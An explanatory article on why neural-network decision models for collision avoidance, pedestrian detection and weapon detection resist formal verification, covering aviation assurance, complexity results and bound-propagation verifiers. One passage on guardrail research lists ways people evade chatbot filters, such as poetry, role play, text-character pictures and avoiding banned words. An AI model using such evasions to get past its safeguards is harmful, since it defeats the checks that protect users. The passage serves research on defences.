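# The limits of verifying AI decision models in autonomous navigation and threat identification

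## What is an AI decision model, and what would it mean to verify one?

An AI decision model is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose output selects or directly informs an action, such as turning, braking or sounding an alarm. Engineers use these models for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, and sometimes for tasks that a hand-written program could do only with far more memory. Verifying a model means showing that its outputs are acceptable for the inputs its makers intend it to handle. Aviation has a slow and expensive but successful method for verifying conventional software. Much of that method fails on a neural network because of how the network acquires its behavior.

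### From sensor to action

Automated systems work in a chain. Sensors such as cameras, radar and transponders produce raw measurements. Perception turns these into a description of the surroundings, such as an aircraft two miles off and closing, or a person at the kerb. A decision step then picks a response, which motors, brakes or people carry out. Errors can enter at every link. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work by Burton and Herd in tracing the uncertainty in automated driving along this chain: nobody can list everything that happens on a road, sensors are noisy and capture only part of it, and the system has to infer its decision from their output. A trained model may sit in perception, in the decision step or in both. A model that only recognises things still counts as a decision model if an action follows directly from its output.

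A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on the sum. In many networks, it first replaces a negative sum with zero (the ReLU operation). Before training, the weights are random and the outputs useless. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, and a loss function expresses the gap between the actual and wanted outputs as a single number. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to shrink that number, moves each one slightly, and goes on to the next batch. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable parameters this way, running through 120 million examples 1,200 times over four days. They chose the examples, the number of layers and the loss function,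 and the training procedure set the weights. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network reproduced the intended turning instructions only 72 to 74% of the time, compared with 90 to 94% with a loss that penalized changes of ranking more heavily.

### Three systems

That network belongs to ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of a new family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers calculated scores for every advisory in advance and stored them in a table that filled hundreds of gigabytes. Even when reduced by a factor of 180, the table covered a grid of 120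 million situations and took over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so Julian and colleagues trained their network to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. They later split the job among 45 smaller networks to make it faster. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of such networks, describes a version in which each of the 45 has five inputs, five outputs, six hidden layers and 300 nodes in all. Perception is conventional, with a filter turning noisy sensor readings into a weighted set of possible situations before any network scores them.

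The idea is still at the research stage. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work with simplified open-source stand-ins for the ACAS X tables. They note that the full tables do not fit on current avionics, where a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

A self-driving car's pedestrian detector takes in camera images, often with radar or laser measurements, and outputs the locations of the people it finds. A planner then brakes or steers. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network takes only five as input. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h.

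The third system is a security camera that flags weapons. A model scores each video frame for objects that look like guns or knives, and the system alerts a guard or the police when the score passes a threshold. The model doesn't control any machinery, but armed people may act on its output within seconds, and a person carrying a weapon has a strong reason to fool it.

### Verification, validation, assurance

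A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot because it depends on assumptions about the world.

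The ACAS Xu work shows that a network can depart from its specification without being dangerous. If the table is taken as the specification, Julian and colleagues' first network was wrong at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million situations where its best-scoring advisory differed from the table's. But in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network led to fewer near mid-air collisions than the table did, 1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55. The later array of 45 networks performed about as well as a revised table. The original table was itself an approximation, coarse between its grid points, and the first network smoothed it out. A network that matched the table perfectly would have reproduced its weaknesses.

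Assurance is justified confidence that harmful failures will be rarer than a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but count it as assurance only if it supports a reasoned claim about how often failures will occur. In critical industries, engineers set out that claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them in a document called an assurance case.

Such a claim holds only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as road types, weather, speeds and time of day. Assurance that a pedestrian detector works on dry city streets in daylight does not extend to a snowstorm. Validation covers the choice of both the domain's boundary and the requirements within it. For example, when someone runs across the road at more than 5 km/h, the European rule lets the vehicle switch from avoiding the collision to reducing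 its severity, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

### What "black box" means

Writers on AI safety use "black box" in at least three senses. Often they mean a model whose inner workings nobody understands, even if engineers can inspect every weight. Nolte and colleagues use the term this way for models with up to trillions of parameters, which interact in ways no human can follow without some simplifying aid.

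In other work, "black box" means that an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats this as normal for proprietary commercial models, and as a barrier to any proof technique that needs the network's structure. A school that buys a weapon-detecting camera from a vendor is likely to have only this limited access.

The remaining sense describes an engineer's policy of not relying on a component to behave well, whatever is known about its internals, and designing the rest of the system accordingly. Bloomfield and Rushby place this policy at one end of a spectrum, with full reliance on the model at the other. They compare the policy with an older practice for off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems.

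Publishing a model's weights gives people access to the model but does not help them understand it. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, are small and open to inspection, yet a designer may still refuse to trust them. Refusing to trust a model means only that the safety argument must hold up without that trust, not that the model is bad.

### How rare a failure has to be

The usual limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A historical appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per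 hour for all system failures. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion from the wording of the requirement, which is that no such failure should be expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each.

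The number applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and the FAA states that it is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The number should be used for hazards that can be controlled statistically. The FAA relies on disciplined development and checking to guard against mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

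For cars, the calculation starts with the death rate under human drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a projected rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the speed Bloomfield and Rushby assume, the 2025 rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. They consider a target of one death per billion miles, roughly a tenth of the human rate. That equals 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. The European Commission also mentions 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, based on European accident data, as an indicative criterion that manufacturers may replace with another if they can justify it.

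The public may demand more safety than this. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen as saying that even 320 deaths a year in Germany from driverless cars, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. A system a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same range as for airliners. These figures cover the whole vehicle, so the pedestrian detector's share is smaller still. Neither derivation fits the weapon-flagging camera, because its harms (a missed gun, an armed response to an umbrella) do not increase with hours of operation in any simple way.

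### How conventional software earns confidence

Showing rates like these by observation alone would take around a billion hours of failure-free testing, so engineers rely on knowledge of how the software works. They begin by identifying hazards, then write requirements for what the system must do to prevent them. They develop the requirements into detailed specifications, and the specifications into code. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, calls for every requirement to be traceable to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code to be traceable to a requirement. In Bloomfield and Rushby's outline, engineers must show that the specifications capture the requirements, that the code matches the specifications, and that anything in the code beyond the requirements does no harm.

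Tests come from the requirements too, and structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. The most critical airborne software has to meet a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must enter and leave the program by every route, make every decision come out both ways, make every condition inside a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that raises an alert if an intruder is near and is also either closing or at the same altitude. Its three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

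| Near | Closing | Same altitude | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

Only "near" changes between the first and second rows, and the alert changes with it. The same is true of "closing" in the first and third rows, and of "same altitude" in the last two. If the tests drawn from the requirements never show a condition changing the alert by itself, an engineer investigates, because either a test or a requirement is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

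The code has to be simple enough for this to work. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* mentions bans on recursion and on memory allocation during operation. Verification is also expensive. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* puts it at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

### Where learned weights break the method

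If engineers put the alert rule into a neural network, the program that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero. They can trace that loop to a requirement and verify it in the ordinary way. But the loop is the same whether the network steers away from the intruder or towards it. The two networks differ only in their weights, and Cofer (2023) observes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no weight represents a design choice that anyone could trace to a requirement.

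*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also objects that some models return different outputs for the same input. This applies to models that sample their answers, but not to ACAS Xu, whose networks always return the same scores for the same inputs. Even so, a network can behave repeatably without any requirement explaining its behaviour.

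Structural coverage fails for neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. A network branches only where a sum falls above or below zero, and Cofer notes that tests can reach 100% coverage without detecting unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data. Goodloe makes the same criticism of counting how many nodes the tests activate.

Engineers also lose the ability to understand the design, since a network has no separate part for a task such as turning left. When Julian and colleagues deleted connections from their network, starting with the weakest, the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone, and the changed advisories were spread across the whole range of encounters. An engineer therefore cannot isolate the critical part of a network and examine it closely, as good practice requires for ordinary code.

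How much this matters depends on how serious a failure would be. Cofer points out that when a failure would be minor, aviation practice already comes close to treating software as a black box and testing it against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues cite trained components, including a runway-sign classifier, that proved compatible with conventional processes up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. Above that level, the usual methods fall short, and standards bodies are still developing substitutes.

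Verification depends even more on whether anyone can write a specification. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table can serve as one, and so can rules such as "never report clear of conflict when an intruder is close and dead ahead". Cofer thinks engineers may be able to show that a network of this kind has no unintended behaviour. Vision systems have no comparable specification. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, beyond many gigabytes of pictures of hummingbirds, and the same question applies to a pedestrian half hidden by a van or a pistol under a coat. The European rule specifies what the car must do about an unobstructed pedestrian, but it cannot define which camera images contain one.

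## Why can no one prove that a trained model is right on every input?

A proof that a model is right on every input has to cover all the inputs, rest on an exact statement of what "right" means, and finish in a reasonable time. Each requirement causes a different difficulty, and the number of inputs is the least serious of them, although it looks like the most serious. Some researchers also argue that mathematical logic rules out such proofs altogether, but their theorems do not show this.

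### Too many inputs to check

Image classifiers often take in a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number has 256 possible values. That makes 150,528 numbers per picture and 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible pictures, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰. Even an ACAS Xu network, with only five inputs, has too many possible combinations to check one by one. If a computer stores each input as a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need more than 10³¹ years.

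So nobody can check the inputs one at a time. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y),

where ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. This network always returns the larger of its two inputs. The last two terms add up to y, whatever y is. If x is larger than y, the first term is x − y and the total is x. Otherwise the first term is zero and the total is y. Two cases settle the matter for every pair of real numbers.

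Bollig also gives a network with the same layout but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. A tester might conclude from these results that it, too, finds approximately the larger number. But if both inputs are −5, all three of its inner nodes give zero and the network returns 0.07 instead of −5. The error grows as the inputs fall further below zero. Working through the cases would reveal this error, but tests on positive numbers never would.

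Working through the cases is always possible in principle for a network of this kind. Bollig proves that a single algorithm can answer any question about ReLU networks that people can phrase using linear inequalities over real numbers, combined with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". The algorithm always stops with a correct answer, but someone must first phrase the question in these terms.

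### No formula for a pedestrian

*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems, explains that a formal certificate for a self-driving car would have to state that the car detects and avoids every pedestrian in any image that contains them, whatever the weather or camera angle. "Containing pedestrians" would have to be written as a condition on the 150,528 numbers that encode the image. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, and points out that each part is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. It calls this the grounding problem.

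Pedestrians lack a definition, but hostility is harder still because the image may not even contain the information needed to identify it. A replica pistol and a real one can produce the same pixels, and so can a hand reaching for a knife and a hand reaching for a phone. When two situations with different right answers produce the same image, no formula or model based only on the image can be right about both.

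Researchers have responded by proving weaker properties or finding a substitute for the missing formula. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), most work on formally verifying learned models has focused on a narrow set of properties, above all local robustness. A model is locally robust if its output stays the same for every input within a stated small distance of a given input. Because robustness compares the model only with itself, it has an exact formula but cannot establish that the model is right. For example, a detector that misses every pedestrian because it answers "no pedestrian" to every image is still perfectly robust.

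Labelled training data can serve as a kind of specification, since it records the right answer for each example. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it an implicit specification, but says that it is not mathematically precise and that nobody knows how to make it so. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network in place of a mathematical formula. To specify stop signs, engineers train a reference network to recognise them, and can then try to prove that the car's own network responds properly whenever the reference network detects one. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data so that they do not share systematic errors, and suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply the reference networks. Such a proof would only show that the car's network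 agrees with the reference network. If neither recognises a stop sign caked in snow, the car will not stop for it, even though the proof is valid.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) derives its specification from the model being tested. The method records which nodes tend to be active for a given class, then proves that every input with that pattern of activity gets the same label. The paper reports formally verifying a significant fraction of test images that the model had not seen before, which earlier specifications had not managed. But because the pattern comes from the model itself, the proof can guarantee a wrong label. If an oddly lit pistol activates the "umbrella" pattern, the proof guarantees that the model will label it an umbrella.

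*CAMUS* uses simulation. The simulator places every pedestrian in the scene, so the right answer is known exactly, and the property can be stated precisely in terms of the simulator and the model together. A proof of that property would cover only rendered streets. No proof can settle whether those streets resemble real ones closely enough, so that question is left to validation.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends specifying the whole vehicle's behaviour rather than the model's, for example by requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to write down and doesn't mention pixels or learning. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that analyses perception inside a simulated system, takes the same approach, on the grounds that a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult,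 if not impossible". But a proof about the whole vehicle needs a mathematical description of its surroundings, including how a real street turns into an image. Seshia and colleagues concede that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables. A description broad enough to cover every real situation also allows so many unrealistic ones that the verifier overwhelms engineers with false alarms.

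*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a compromise called a perception contract. For each true state of the world, the contract gives a set of readings, which must include whatever the perception module actually returns over a stated range of conditions. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, for example, the contract might allow any reading from 18 to 22 metres. Engineers can then reason exactly about the rest of the vehicle, using the contract in place of the camera and its network. This is progress because it confines the difficulty to one claim, that the detector's readings stay within the contract on every real image. That claim still depends on how pixels relate to pedestrians, so the evidence for it has to come from sampling rather than proof.

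### How the cases multiply

For ACAS Xu, where engineers can write exact rules, the difficulty is the amount of computation.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One node computes ReLU(x − y), another computes ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output is their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. The first node is on (gives a positive number) when x > y and off (gives zero) otherwise. The second is on when x + y > 1. The boundaries, x = y and x + y = 1, are the diagonals of the square of possible inputs, so they divide it into four triangles. Inside each triangle the network is a linear function, so its highest value there is at a corner.

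| Triangle | Node for x − y | Node for x + y − 1 | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y, x + y ≥ 1 | on | on | 2x − 1 | 1 |
| x ≥ y, x + y ≤ 1 | on | off | x − y | 1 |
| x ≤ y, x + y ≥ 1 | off | on | x + y − 1 | 1 |
| x ≤ y, x + y ≤ 1 | off | off | 0 | 0 |

Four short checks prove the specification for every point in the square. If the nodes never switched, one check would be enough. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network without ReLU or anything like it reduces to a single linear function, and that standard verification questions about it become linear programs, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. But such a network could not do what ACAS Xu does, because its output could only rise or fall at a constant rate with each input.

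Each additional node can cut every existing region in two, so n nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 nodes of one ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The true number is smaller because many combinations of on and off contradict each other. Similarly, ten lines can divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, rather than 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Fifty nodes in a single layer that reads five inputs can produce at most about 2.4 million combinations, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. But an image model has so many inputs that a layer of fifty nodes could produce all 2⁵⁰.

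### The reachability problem

Computer scientists study this difficulty through the reachability problem, which is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network that satisfies one set of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another set. To check that ACAS Xu never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and dead ahead, an engineer writes "close and dead ahead" as inequalities on the inputs and "clear of conflict scores best" as inequalities on the outputs. If no input that satisfies the first set leads to an output that satisfies the second, the rule holds everywhere.

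Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the offending input as the evidence, which could be checked by running it through the network. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof gave no reason why some offending input should have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which nodes are on and which are off. Once the list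 is fixed, the rest of the problem is linear, so a linear program can quickly find a matching input or show that there is none. Their fuller account, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), derives the missing bound on digits from the same argument.

Both proofs show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP by translating a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause. A network can compute the logic if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For instance, 1 − x reverses x, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if at least one of x, y and z is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. The translation also has to stop inputs such as 0.4 from satisfying the network when no true-or-false setting satisfies the puzzle. Katz and colleagues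 added a small component whose output was supposed to stay within a narrow range only for inputs very near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the output stays within that range for every input from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues later corrected this half in another way, but left the other half as it was.

The repaired result applies even to very simple networks. The problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights are limited to one positive value, one negative value and zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even estimating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. It also gives strong evidence that having few inputs helps only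 up to a point, because the computation needed grows as a power of the network's size, and that power rises with the number of inputs.

For networks that use smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh instead of ReLU, an algorithm that can settle every exact question may not even exist. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because sigmoid and tanh involve exponentials, such an algorithm exists only if one exists for arithmetic with the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether one does in the 1950s, and the question was still open when the paper was written. If a small error is allowed, the problem is NP-complete again, so the result is more a reason to prefer ReLU or accept approximate answers than a reason to give up on verification.

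### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness describes how the effort of checking grows over all possible networks and questions, including ones built to be difficult. It does not predict how long checking one particular network will take. An engineer with a finished collision-avoidance network needs to check only that network, which may be easy.

The difficulty of a proof depends largely on how many nodes can switch on or off within the region being checked. In the two-node example, suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1 and y between 0.2 and 0.3. Then x − y is at least 0.6 and x + y − 1 is at least 0.1, so both nodes stay on throughout the region and only one of the four cases remains. Sälzer and Lange prove more generally that if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, reachability takes only polynomial time, however large the rest of the network becomes. Verification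 tools use shortcuts of this kind.

Exact verification can be hard even when a network's weights are not finely tuned, so the slight randomness of training does not guarantee an easy case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this by translating 3SAT puzzles into networks with four ReLU nodes per clause. Each network's largest output equals one third of the greatest number of clauses that any setting of the variables can satisfy. It is NP-hard to tell whether all of a puzzle's clauses can be satisfied or at most nine tenths of them, even when one of the two is known to be true. The difference in largest output between these cases grows with the number of clauses, and a small random change to every weight almost never hides it. Therefore, no exact verifier can be fast on average over such changes for every starting network, unless randomised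 algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, which few experts believe.

The result removes one reason for optimism, but Soltanalian states that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian also lists conditions that might still make verification fast, such as outputs that only rise as an input rises, a small number of inputs, few nodes that can switch, or wide safety margins produced by training.

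A single input is enough to show that a network violates its specification, and the violation is quick to demonstrate once someone finds that input. In general, there is no comparably short proof that a network meets its specification, so proving that it does may require ruling out a violation on every possible input.

### Networks that act again and again

So far this section has considered only a single output from the network. In a vehicle, the network acts repeatedly, and the world changes between actions, so each action is based on new measurements. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will ever reach a forbidden state.

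Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a system that runs a neural network in a loop will reach a forbidden state. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are minimal computers whose programs can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is at zero. A classic result shows that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and whose three outputs are their values one step later. The outputs become the next inputs, so each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The forbidden state is the line marked "stop", so an algorithm that could always decide whether the system reaches it could also decide whether the program halts. The result holds even for a network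 with six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state, in an environment that only feeds the outputs back as inputs.

The construction needs counters that can grow without limit and an unlimited number of steps, but a collision-avoidance encounter lasts only about a minute. If the number of steps is fixed and the surroundings follow linear rules, the repeated passes amount to one larger ReLU network, which Bollig's result covers. Real aircraft do not follow linear rules, though, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that non-linear motion makes the question undecidable even over a limited time, giving ACAS Xu as an example. It adds that this is true whatever the controller is made of, so the same limit applies to a conventional autopilot.

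Engineers work around this limit by calculating a larger set that is certain to include every state the system can reach. If that set contains no collisions, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, and they try a tighter set. This method can prove many individual systems safe, and it does not contradict any theorem because it sometimes gives no answer.

### Does incompleteness forbid safety proofs?

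In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a computer could list the axioms. Two recent papers apply a later version of this idea to AI. That version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

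Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system can certify high complexity only up to a limit. Suppose a system could prove that no program shorter than a million bits prints a particular string. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that reaches such a conclusion, and prints that proof's string. The program needs some fixed machinery, perhaps 10,000 bits, plus 20 bits to write the number one million. So a program of about 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot contain such a proof, even though almost every long string is that complex.

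*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applied this argument to guardrails, the checks that stop a chatbot from acting on forbidden requests. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced the paper as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

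Vassilev's theorem is that for any checker there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. In the proof, that truth is Chaitin's statement about complexity, "every algorithm that outputs this prompt is longer than n". It is not "this prompt is forbidden", which is Vassilev's own example of what a checker might have to establish. A filter can work without determining how far a prompt could be compressed. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and nobody can prove how complex most of the very long ones are. The theorem is true of this policy, but a simple text search still catches every forbidden prompt.

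The proof also involves searching through the forbidden prompts one by one, which is possible only if some procedure can already separate forbidden prompts from permitted ones. That procedure would itself be a perfect filter for the policy. Vassilev gives a second version for real chatbots, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of prompts is then finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would settle every case, so the obstacle is the list's impossible length, not logic. One branch of that proof even counts the checker as failing when it does not verify a false statement.

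None of this makes guardrails reliable. A word list is a poor stand-in for the harm its makers want to prevent, so an attacker who wants explosives can describe them without using the word "bomb". Vassilev documents many such evasions, including poetry, role play and pictures drawn in text characters. They support NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, keep updating the defences and plan for the attacks that succeed. But they illustrate the specification problem, and the advice does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

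Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and extends the claim to autonomous vehicles. Hasan writes each case as one string that contains the input, the system's output and the policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. Hasan proves that, for any large enough n, no proof can show that a particular case both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

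The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Chaitin's result already rules out a proof of the part about complexity, so nobody can prove that part together with any other claim. Compliance plays no role in the argument. The theorem would remain true if "complies with the policy" were replaced by "contains a whole number of bits", but that would not show that bits are impossible to count.

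A small example shows that the conclusion is false. Suppose a case complies if its last bit is 1, which might stand for "brakes on". Exactly half of all strings of any length comply, so the example meets Hasan's one assumption, that compliant cases make up at least some fixed share of all strings for infinitely many lengths. Some of these compliant strings are as complex as strings of their length can be, yet a verifier can certify each of them by reading one bit. The same holds for any policy that a computer can check by a calculation on the given case, because a record of the calculation is a proof. A rule about stopping distance, for example, needs only a few numbers from the string, however complex the remaining million are.

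Hasan's remedy depends on this. The paper recommends that each output carry a certificate of compliance, which a checker verifies. That checker fits Hasan's definition of a verifier, which accepts or rejects proofs about individual cases. If the certificates work, a fixed verifier is certifying complex cases after all.

Incompleteness does apply to controllers that run without end. Suppose one fixed proof system could prove the safety of every safe system of the kind that Schilling and Zimmermann describe, each starting from a single state. A computer could then simulate any such system step by step while searching for a proof that it is safe. Eventually either the simulation would reach the forbidden state or the search would find a proof, so the computer would have decided a question that no algorithm can decide. Therefore, for any sound proof system, some controllers are safe but have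 no proof of safety within it. The same is true of ordinary programs, yet engineers have verified those for decades. They only had to verify the program they were building, and they could write it in a way that made a proof feasible.

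## What can formal verification prove about neural networks today?

Verification tools can now answer precisely stated questions about particular neural networks, including one with 138 million parameters. They compute bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, and split the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. The value of the result depends mostly on the region. For ACAS Xu, the region can include every encounter of a certain kind, such as all those with an intruder close and dead ahead, while for a camera image it is usually a set of pictures that look the same to a person.

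### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and its output is

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. The specification requires that the output never exceed 1.2. A graph shows that it meets this requirement, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to use arithmetic.

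The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 2. ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the second term also lies between 0 and 2. The output is the first term minus the second, so it lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but don't help, because 2 is more than 1.2. The upper bound combines the highest first term, which needs x to be 1, with the lowest second term, which needs x to be 0.5 or less.

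A better form of bound propagation keeps x in the formulas. The first node stays on throughout the range, so ReLU(x) is just x. The second node can switch, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is x/2, which joins the node's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line is a(x − 0.5), where the slope a can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting the lower line into the formula gives an upper limit on the output:

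2x − 4a(x − 0.5).

If a is 0, this limit is 2x, which can be as high as 2. If a is 0.5, the x terms cancel and the limit is 1 for every x. The upper line gives a lower limit of 2x − 2x, or 0. So the output always lies between 0 and 1, and the specification holds.

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can search for the best one. α,β-CROWN does this with gradient-based optimization, which is also used to train networks. It won the latest annual competition between verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

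### Splitting the problem

In a large network, thousands of nodes may switch within the region. Each pair of lines adds some slack, so the limits may be too loose even with the best slopes. Branch-and-bound tightens them by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately.

Suppose the verifier had stopped at a slope of 0, where the limit of 2 is too high to prove the specification. It could then split on the node that can switch. If the node is off, x is at most 0.5 and the output is 2x, which is at most 1. If the node is on, x is at least 0.5 and the output is 2x − 4(x − 0.5), or 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1. Both branches satisfy the specification, which completes the proof. If one branch's limit were still above 1.2, the verifier would split only that branch again.

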